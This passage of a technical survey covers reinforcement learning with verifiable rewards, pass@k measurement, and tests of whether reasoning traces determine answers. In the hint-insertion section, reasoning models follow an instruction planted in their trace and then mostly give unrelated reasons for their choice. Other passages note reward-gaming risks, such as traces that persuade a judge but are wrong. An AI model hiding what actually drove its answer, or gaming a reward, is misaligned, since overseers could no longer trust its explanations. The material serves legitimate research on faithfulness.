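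| Teacher and checker | SFT on correct traces if the student cannot yet write usable ones; on-policy distillation or DPO; RLVR | Scores after a short RLVR run, not just before it |
| Checkers for many subjects | Shared SFT; a specialist for each subject; multi-teacher distillation | Each subject separately, including those without a specialist |
| Teacher only | SFT on the teacher's traces; on-policy distillation, or DPO on pairs from the teacher and a weaker model | Repetitive text, growing length and copied style |
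| Checker only, some problems solved | RLVR; SFT on the model's own correct traces; RLVR again | Flawed traces that pass, and loss of variety |
| Checker only, almost no problems solved | Easier problems or traces written with the answer as a hint; SFT on those that pass; RLVR | Traces that copy the answer without deriving it |
| Neither, but reference answers exist | SFT on human-written solutions; reinforcement learning with the likelihood of the reference answer as the reward | Traces that shrink to almost nothing |
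| Neither, and no reference answers | SFT on human-written solutions; DPO on pairs ranked by people or a judging model | Responses that persuade the judge but are wrong |

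## Measuring whether training added ability

A higher score after training can mean that the model solves problems it could not solve before, or that it more often finds solutions it used to find only occasionally, which is called sharpening. Pass@1 rises either way, so researchers also compare pass@k at large $k$.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with a chance of 0.1. After training, it solves the first with a chance of 0.9 and never solves the second. These are the averages over both problems:

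| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The trained model does better than the base model with up to six attempts, but worse with seven or more. Training made it more likely to solve the first problem but left it unable to solve the second.

Saying that a model could not solve a problem is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. A model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce a solution to any problem. A model with a 1.2% pass rate on a problem still has about a 5% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

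### Base models ahead at large k

The dispute took its present form with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mainly compared four base models (three from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions trained with GRPO directly after pretraining. The base and trained models had the same prompts, token limit (16,384) and maximum number of attempts per problem (1,024).

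The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them on all six tests as $k$ rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

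Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on 821 held-out competition problems:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. Three of the five other algorithms tested scored slightly above the base model at pass@256. The evidence that this training added no ability is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always removes some.

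By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces stayed above its base model across the whole curve. Cui and colleagues' distilled student, however, solved no new problems, perhaps because its teacher came from the same starting model.

### Longer training and lucky guesses

One reply is that these training runs were too short and too narrow. The team behind ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, suspected that earlier experiments covered a single subject and ended before real exploration could start. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the ProRL team observed new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. More training steps alone are not enough, since pass@256 kept falling in Yue and colleagues' longest run.

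In another reply, Wen and colleagues argue that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. They propose CoT-pass@k, which counts a rollout only if both the trace and the answer are right. With the four traces for 29 + 57, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.15 but produces the sound trace with probability only 0.10. Pass@10 is therefore 0.80, while CoT-pass@10 is 0.65.

One study compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version trained by DAPO, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge each trace several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-pass@k up to $k = 1{,}024$ on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH500, and there was none on Minerva.

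Lucky guesses cannot fully explain why the curves cross, because Yue and colleagues also found this in programming, where a guess rarely passes all the tests. They also read traces for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, and found at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. Their check of AIME traces covered only six or seven problems per model, too few to contradict Wen and colleagues. The automated judge may also have favored the trained model's writing style.

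Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO makes sound traces more likely on average if sound traces lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do. An individual flawed trace can still become more likely. In their training run, many easy problems reached a pass rate near 1 while a substantial share of the traces remained flawed.

### New combinations of known skills

Ordinary mathematics tests cannot show whether training added ability, because outsiders rarely know what a base model has already seen. Several groups have therefore taught models separate skills and tested whether reinforcement learning can teach the models to combine them. In a 2025 task by Yuan and colleagues, each skill is a function that changes a text string, and a problem nests several functions, as in $f(g(x))$. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of these functions and finds that reinforcement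 learning substantially improves accuracy across nesting depths.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used invented biographies, so no answer could come from pretraining. Their questions required a 1.5-billion-parameter model to combine facts it had memorized with facts in the prompt. They prepared it in two ways:

| Supervised fine-tuning | Familiar question patterns | Relations absent from training questions |
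|---|---|---|
| On the combined questions | 90% | 18% |
| On the two skills separately | 35% | 24% |

Reinforcement learning on combined questions then greatly improved the model that had learned the skills separately, and the improvement persisted at $k = 512$. For the model that had practiced combined questions, the curves before and after reinforcement learning met by $k = 32$. The same algorithm therefore appeared to add ability to the first model but only sharpen existing ability in the second.

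The training problems have to require combinations of skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often exceeded 69% accuracy on individual mathematical skills after training on them, but usually failed when a problem required two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills helps much less with combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

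The model also needs some initial success. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. Supervised fine-tuning on compositions produced most of the gain, bringing accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

Pass@k shows whether a model solved a problem but not how. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) therefore represented each solution to the arithmetic game Countdown as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve larger problems and use tree shapes that were absent from training. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones.

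### Two experiments from 2026

The most tightly controlled evidence for sharpening comes from Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model modular arithmetic with made-up symbols for the numbers. Half of the problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and half asked for the unknown starting number. The model learned to work forward through the operations, backward, or both, on problems of two to five steps. They then applied GRPO and tested each version on problems of six to nine steps:

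| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Then GRPO on 2–5 steps | 18.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| Then GRPO on 6–9 steps | 50.8% | 58.3% | 95.7% |

A model that could use both methods initially selected between them at random, but within about 40 GRPO steps it learned which one suited each type of problem. A model that could use only one method got better at it but never learned the other. The forward-only model's accuracy at finding unknown starting numbers went from 10.7% to 11.0%.

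Reinforcement learning could also extend a model's ability from chains of two linked problems to chains of three to five, but only if the fine-tuning data had included chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' results. Different starting success rates may explain much of the conflict, since Cheng and colleagues' model already answered 24% to 35% of combined questions correctly. The arithmetic experiments were also small, with at most 1,000 GRPO steps, and used a KL penalty that discouraged large changes to the model.

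By contrast, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to supply the first successes that the model lacked. They sampled 256 attempts per training problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. A teacher wrote traces for 20 problems near that limit, and the model trained on these before GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times.

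Across five models and three mathematics tests, plain RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. Of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. The total number unsolved fell only to 350, so the trained models also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

This is strong evidence that a whole training procedure can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the teacher's traces make it weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone. Some starting scores were also surprisingly low. One model solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on its first attempt, although Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge mathematical traces, so part of the gain may come from better formatting or from finishing within the length limit.

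### When outcome rewards find the right steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a theory of when combinations are learnable. Their model already has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each step of the trace. A verifier checks only the result. For each possible choice, they define the task-advantage ratio:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{skill chosen at this step})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{another skill chosen})}.$$

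They prove that the average update to a skill's score is proportional to

$$P(\text{skill} \mid \text{pass})\,\big(1 - P(\text{skill})\big)\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right).$$

Training therefore favors a skill when $R$ is above 1 and suppresses it when $R$ is below 1. If every correct choice has a ratio of at least $1 + \alpha$ and every wrong one has a ratio below 1, training finds the right combination. The number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the trace's length.

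The size of $\alpha$ depends on whether getting some steps right raises the chance of passing. If each wrong step independently halves that chance, $\alpha$ is at least 1 at any length. In a parity problem, the model must choose which of $d$ bits to include in a product. Any wrong choice reduces its chance of passing to 50%, so getting most choices right doesn't help. For an untrained model, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 bits, and learning time grows exponentially with $d$.

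Training can also settle on a worse combination. In their example, the problem is the number 1 or 2, equally often, and the model writes two more numbers. Writing 1 twice always passes, while writing 2 twice passes only if the problem is 1. Let $p$ be the initial chance of writing 1 at each step. A response that starts with 1 passes with probability $p$, and one that starts with 2 passes with probability $(1-p)/2$, so

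$$R = \frac{2p}{1-p}.$$

$R$ is above 1 only if $p$ is above 1/3. If $p$ starts at 0.25, $R$ is 0.67, so training drives the model to write 2 twice. Pass@1 rises from 0.34 to 0.50, while pass@64 falls from 0.99 to 0.50, much as in the two-problem example. Giving both problems equal weight, as maximum likelihood does, would avoid this, because every passing response to problem 2 writes 1 twice.

The theory also helps explain why the two sides can describe the same result differently. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct choices, each with a probability of 0.5. The base model has about a one-in-a-million chance of making them all, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises each probability to 0.99, the pass rate rises to 82%. Training only sharpened each step, but the model can now solve a problem that it previously could not solve in practice. The theory treats the skills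 themselves as fixed, so it cannot be used to determine whether training can create a new one.

### The stage where Olmo 3 lost diversity

Pass@k depends on varied attempts, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced where that variety disappears. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including its Think and Instruct versions and several RL-Zero models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 responses, removed the traces, and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity:

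| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the loss of diversity in Think. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the training data, because the traces came from only two teachers. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some diversity when it trained on more varied sources, but DPO then removed much of it. The data also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the number of teachers mattered. Making Think answer without a trace did not restore diversity, so the trace format was not the cause.

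Not all of this loss of diversity is harmful. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained when only correct programs were compared, so most of the lost diversity was among incorrect programs. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained. RL-Zero kept its diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think.

These measurements cover final answers, so they could miss a loss of variety in the reasoning itself. They still show that comparing a finished model only with its base is risky, because researchers can mistakenly attribute narrowing that happened during fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues avoided this problem in mathematics by studying models that had not been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning.

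### What new proofs show

In 2026, reasoning models proved several long-standing conjectures. The models had no complete proof to memorize, so these results show that a finished system can produce solutions nobody had written down. They are much better evidence of this than a high score on old competition problems.

A proof found by a model does not show which training stage made the difference. A developer may run the model many times and keep the one proof that passes a checker, which is success at a very large $k$, where $k$ is the number of attempts. The base model might have found the same proof with equal resources, or it might have had almost no chance of finding it. To find out, developers would have to give the checkpoints from before and after each stage the same tools, checker and computing budget. Even then, success on one theorem would be little evidence of how often the model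 can prove others.

### A measurement protocol

A developer who wants to know whether a training stage added ability can proceed as follows:

1. Choose problems that appeared after the training data of every model in the comparison, or generate new ones, and keep them out of all training stages.
2. Test the base model and the checkpoint after each stage, including SFT and DPO.
3. Give every model the same number of attempts and the same token limit. Choose the best prompt format and temperature for each model on separate problems, so that formatting errors don't pass for missing ability.
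4. Compare total computation too. If the trained model writes 8,000 tokens per response and the base model writes 1,000, the base model can make eight attempts for the price of one.
5. Plot pass@k from $k = 1$ to the largest affordable value, using the counting formula, and report where the curves cross.
6. List the problems gained and lost. Sample the base model further on the gained ones, because a pass rate of 0.1% still produces no success in 256 attempts 77% of the time.
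7. Check the traces on problems with few right answers, where lucky guesses matter most.
8. Add control runs with random rewards and, if a teacher supplied traces, with SFT on those traces alone.
9. Repeat the comparison on several families of base models and report each one separately. In Cai and colleagues' results, plain RLVR raised average pass@256 by 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, a difference that the overall average of −0.5 conceals.

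## Testing whether the trace determines the answer

Pass rates measure how often a model is right, but they don't reveal whether its answers depend on its traces. If a trace works like a program, changing it should change the answer. Researchers therefore edit the trace, keep the problem fixed and compare the answers. They also look for the answer in the network's activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer. For 29 + 57, the main tests are:

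| Test | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace and force an answer | Stop after "write 6" | Whether the text so far is enough to fix the answer | Whether the model would have changed its answer later |
| Delete the trace | Put "..." in its place | Whether the model can answer without it | Whether the model uses the trace when it has one |
| Replace a step | Change "carry 1" to "carry 2", which should give 96 | Whether the answer follows the written step | If nothing changes, whether the model ignored the error or corrected it |
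| Insert a hint | Add "I must not answer 86" | Whether text in the trace can move the answer | Whether the model's own reasoning has as much influence |
| Read the activations | Predict the answer before the first word of the trace | Whether the network already contains information that predicts the answer | Whether the model uses that information |

### Where the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after every sentence in turn, closed the reasoning section and made the model answer immediately. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the model's top choice for the first token of its answer after $i$ sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, $p_i - p_{i-1}$. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on MATH500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled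 at a single sentence.

The tests covered gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B on MATH500, the 2025 AIME, ZebraLogic and GPQA. The point at which the forced answer settled depended more on the model than on the task. It often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. After that point, the traces often still contained doubts and rechecks, but these had little effect on the forced answer.

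To test the two parts of the trace separately, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5. These are the shares of answers that stayed the same:

| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference between errors before the boundary and errors after it. With the earlier errors, the researchers also removed the later text, where the model might have corrected them. With the later errors, they left the first part intact. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. This suggests that the model still uses the later steps, although Scalena and colleagues call them epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it.

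An early boundary also doesn't mean that the trace was unnecessary, because the study included only traces where the model gave a wrong answer without one. A developer can't use this method to stop generation at the boundary, because finding it requires the complete trace. A small classifier that predicted the boundary from activations saved 39% of the tokens on MATH500 but kept 89% of the accuracy. A more cautious setting saved 26% and kept 98%.

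### Which steps raise the chance of success

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple (2026) let the model continue from each partial trace instead of forcing an answer. They defined the potential of a partial trace as the chance that the continuation ends in the right answer, and estimated it from 128 continuations. The method is close to how Math-Shepherd scores steps, but its purpose is to explain a trace that the model has already written.

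They looked for four patterns in traces that reached the right answer on the 2024 AIME. An insight is a sharp rise in potential, and a tangent is a sharp fall. In a late spike, the potential stays near zero almost until the end. In a steady trace, it hardly ever falls.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 40% | 62% | 46% | 37% | 55% | 36% |
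| Tangent | 5% | 9.5% | 33% | 40% | 41% | 18% |
| Late spike | 20% | 14% | 6% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Steady | 45% | 42% | 15% | 17% | 15% | 36% |

In one trace, the potential fell when Qwen2.5-7B tried an inequality that gave too loose a bound. It rose when the model identified a symmetry in the problem and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last rise came from simple arithmetic that the model often got wrong, so the steps that matter most for a model are not always the ones a reader would pick out.

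Bachmann and colleagues link late spikes in the potential to lucky guesses, which fits the concern that pass@k counts correct answers reached without sound reasoning. A flat stretch is harder to interpret, because a model may do a step such as a long multiplication correctly every time, leaving the potential unchanged even though the answer depends on the result.

When given the first 20% of a stronger model's trace, Qwen3-0.6B could solve AIME problems that it had previously failed. This worked with traces from Qwen3-32B and from gpt-oss-20b, which belongs to a different model family. A model can therefore use at least some of the useful content in a trace that another model wrote.

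### Deleting the trace

Two studies seem to contradict each other on whether models need their traces. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) erased the traces of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and accuracy on MATH500 and the AIME fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaced traces with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, at most 20% of the answers changed.

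The tasks explain much of the difference, because many of the questions Cox and colleagues used need little step-by-step work. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of two-choice question. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether some behavior was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible.

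The 20% figure also understates how much the trace mattered, because a model guessing at random between two choices keeps its original answer half the time. A model that had to guess on 40% of the questions would therefore change only 20% of its answers. Each rate comes from 50 questions, so a measured 20% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 11% to 33%.

He and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the role of difficulty. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. If a researcher replaces the trace with something that doesn't depend on its content, the model's accuracy can't exceed this ceiling, so

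$$\text{accuracy lost} \ge \text{accuracy with the trace} - \text{ceiling}.$$

If a model can reach at most 60% accuracy on a task without a trace, a model that scores 95% with one must lose at least 35 points when the trace is erased, however it was trained. Nobody knows this ceiling for most tasks, including competition mathematics. It is known for combining a long series of permutations, where it equals the accuracy of random guessing. Small transformers that solved this task with a trace fell to that accuracy when researchers erased the trace.

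Shuffling the sentences in a finished mathematics trace did not hurt the model's answers, but shuffling the tokens hurt them as much as erasing the trace. The model can often find the answer in one of the sentences, wherever that sentence appears, so the test doesn't show that sentence order was unimportant while the model was writing the trace.

### Wrong traces and inserted hints

A model that can answer without a trace may still follow one it is given. Cox and colleagues replaced correct traces with wrong ones that supported the opposite answer. On anachronism questions, this changed more than half of every model's answers, even though traces improved accuracy less on those questions than on logic or sports questions.

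Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested larger reasoning models with inserted hints. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose an item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to avoid that item. An extreme hint gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a plausible hint gave a milder one, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. There were 100 responses per request, model and condition, or 45,000 in total. The table shows how often the item still appeared, and how often the model mentioned the hint's reasoning when asked why it had left the item out:

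| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item appears, no hint | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item appears, extreme hint | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item appears, plausible hint | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Reason disclosed, extreme hint | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Reason disclosed, plausible hint | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

This is strong evidence that text in a trace can change the answer. But the hints were direct instructions, and the questions had no single right answer that the model could have given despite the hint. A hint to give a wrong answer to a sum might have much less effect.

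The disclosure rates measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what produced the answer. When the models didn't disclose the hint, they often gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to include a range of scientific fields. A model's later explanation is therefore poor evidence of what influenced its answer, even when the cause is written in its own trace.

### Predicting the answer before the trace

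A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations. Cox and colleagues applied one just before the first word of the trace. They report AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case; guessing gives 0.5. AUC was 0.69 to 0.88 on the logic questions and 0.81 to 1.00 on the other three tasks. Overall, probes did worse on tasks where traces helped more, as expected if the model works out those answers while writing the trace.

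*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that, before the first reasoning token, probes could predict whether a reasoning model would decide to call a software tool. The paper tested two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The probes' AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

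A prediction doesn't show that the model has already decided, because the question itself may reveal the decision. For example, if none of the available tools fits the request, a person could also predict that the model won't call one. Both studies therefore used steering, which adds the average difference in activations between the two choices to the network as it runs.

By the paper's summary, steering flipped 7% to 79% of tool decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. These are the rates at the strongest setting:

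| Direction of change | Qwen3-4B | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, from tool to no tool | 49% | 11% |
| When2Call, from no tool to tool | 62% | 21% |
| BFCL, from tool to no tool | 26% | 58% |
| BFCL, from no tool to tool | 53% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so general disruption alone does not explain the effect. The traces often justified the new choice. For example, when a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool controlled the volume, the steered Qwen model gave reasons for setting the volume to 100.

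However, both studies kept steering while the model wrote its response, so the results show that the direction can influence the choice, but not that the model made the choice before the trace began. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it wrote a trace than when it answered directly, with flip rates of 26% to 62% against 18% to 29%. This may be because a longer response leaves more opportunities for steering to affect the answer.

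### Needing a trace and being moved by one

Most of these results are consistent with each other if we separate whether the model needs the trace from whether the trace can change its answer. On easy two-choice questions, the model often leans toward an answer from the start and can give it without a trace, but a wrong trace can still change that answer. On competition problems, the model usually needs the trace until its answer stops changing, and much of the trace after that point is redundant.

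The kind of model matters too, but the evidence doesn't support a simple division between chat models and reasoning models. Early probes worked on both when the choice was binary, and the three reasoning models that Scalena and colleagues tested settled at very different points. None of these studies compared both kinds of model on the same tasks with every test, so nobody knows yet how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the task.

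### What outcome rewards do to the link

An outcome reward favors traces that lead to right answers, but it can't strengthen a link the model doesn't need. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the link before and after training. They cut the trace after each token $k$, found the probability $p_k$ of the model's final answer, and compared it with the probability $p_T$ after the complete trace:

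$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.53 bits.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with reinforcement learning on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, CIR fell on 19 of them, and larger gains in accuracy did not reliably bring larger gains in CIR. However, a low CIR can mean either that the trace has little effect on the answer or that its effect comes early. If the probability of the answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after 13% of the trace, CIR is only about 0.07, even if that first part was essential.

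A second experiment, in which the researchers trained models to answer directly, helps distinguish the two. On tasks where the reasoning model ended with low scores for both CIR and the clarity of its reasoning, direct answering was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, reasoning was 18 points more accurate. The model had apparently learned to solve the first group of tasks without relying on its trace.

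On eight tasks where CIR had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the answers, before reinforcement learning. CIR then ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy was higher too. Adding CIR to the outcome reward also raised CIR, with no loss of accuracy. Such a reward needs care, because a model could also raise its CIR by delaying when it settles on an answer.

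*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, argues that outcome rewards often leave useless tokens in traces. This is consistent with GRPO, which gives every token in a successful response the same credit. On hard problems, however, models trained with an outcome reward still need the trace. He et al. found the same dependence in models trained with GRPO, whether the reward was correct or random.

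These experiments did not test preference training. Its effect probably depends on whether the judge sees the trace, but a judge who sees it can still reward a convincing trace that did not influence the answer.

### Language drift

Outcome rewards may also change the language of the trace. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argued in October that this drift has no upper limit under an outcome reward but does have one under SFT. They define it as the average KL divergence of human language from the model:

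$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

Their theory treats training as any series of models in which the training measure never gets worse. For an outcome reward, this means the average reward never falls. Because that reward depends only on the answers, training can make human-like traces arbitrarily improbable without lowering it.

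With SFT, the average loss must not rise above its starting value $C$. Suppose a problem and response together have probability $d$ in the distribution behind the demonstrations. Their contribution to the loss is $-d \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$, which cannot exceed $C$, so

$$\pi_\theta(o \mid x) \ge e^{-C/d}.$$

Every response therefore keeps some minimum probability, and the drift stays finite. This requires that texts have limited length and that the demonstration distribution gives every possible text some probability.

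The limit can be too loose to matter in practice. With $C = 10$ and $d = 1/1000$, the minimum probability is about $10^{-4343}$. Drift can also grow without limit while the text stays readable, as when a model always writes in one clear style and makes all other human styles ever less probable.

A third theorem states that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. This follows from the definition of drift, which counts making fewer mistakes than people do as drift. If people answer a question correctly 95% of the time, a model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of at least 0.04, and one that fails only once in a million attempts has a drift of at least 0.49. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that readable traces reduce accuracy, and the paper has no experiment on this point.

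Its experiments compare SFT with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, using three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and five runs of each method. Three other models saw part of a trace, but not the problem, and had to guess the answer that the trained model gave. Negative scores mean that traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after SFT:

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
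|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Difference, checkpoints with similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs when a task is new to the model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, while Llama and Gemma had to learn new behavior. Separate runs of Llama or Gemma were also worse at following each other's traces after reinforcement learning than after SFT, so they may have drifted in different directions.

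The pattern fits this hypothesis, but three small models and one dataset can't establish it. The Llama and Gemma models still failed most problems after reinforcement learning, so their traces may have been hard to follow because the reasoning was confused. A terse trace would also get a low score, even if it were written in ordinary language.

Rewarding a trace's appearance can make the trace easier to read, though it sometimes lowers accuracy, and it doesn't ensure that the trace determines the answer.

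### Demonstrations with corrupted steps

SFT keeps the model close to the demonstrated text, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the text as a reader would expect. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems whose steps a program can check. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems with up to 15 operations. Some saw traces from unrelated problems, and others saw traces whose opening sentences had their tokens shuffled together. These are their accuracies in percent:

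| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From an unrelated problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Partly corrupted traces can help. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model scored 74.9% on problems with 15 operations, three times the score without a trace, although none of its traces passed the checker. The shuffled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the later sentences were intact, so the model had useful information.

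Unrelated traces did not help. Models trained on them scored 81.7%, compared with 87.6% for models trained without traces. On problems with 20 or more operations, both scored close to the 15% that a program would get by always answering zero.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam and Palod, 2025) found that models trained on unrelated traces performed about as well as models trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar tasks. Later reinforcement learning made the answers more accurate but not the traces. The two studies may disagree about unrelated traces because they used different tasks. Both trained small specialized models, so their results don't justify using meaningless traces to train a large pretrained model. False lemmas and invented formulas in traces have lowered the accuracy of large pretrained models.

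The model trained on correct traces still gave some right answers with invalid traces, and did so more often on harder problems. The share of its right answers with an invalid trace was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. In about half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, a checker would have to read the problem to find any error.

The source of the demonstrations matters as well. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization* (2026) argues that traces written with the answer already known are less self-contained and therefore less useful for training other models. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same data. Distillation gave higher accuracy on MATH500, but reinforcement learning did better on a version designed to expose reliance on irrelevant features. That version tests which parts of the problem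 influence the answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about the trace.

### A test procedure for a trained model

A developer can test a model with ordinary sampling and a few edits to its traces:

1. Choose problems of several difficulty levels from the intended use. Measure accuracy with the normal trace, with no trace, and with a trace of similar length from another problem. The last condition helps to separate the loss of useful content from the effect of an unusual format.
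2. Cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and force an answer. Record where the final answer settles, separately for right and wrong answers.
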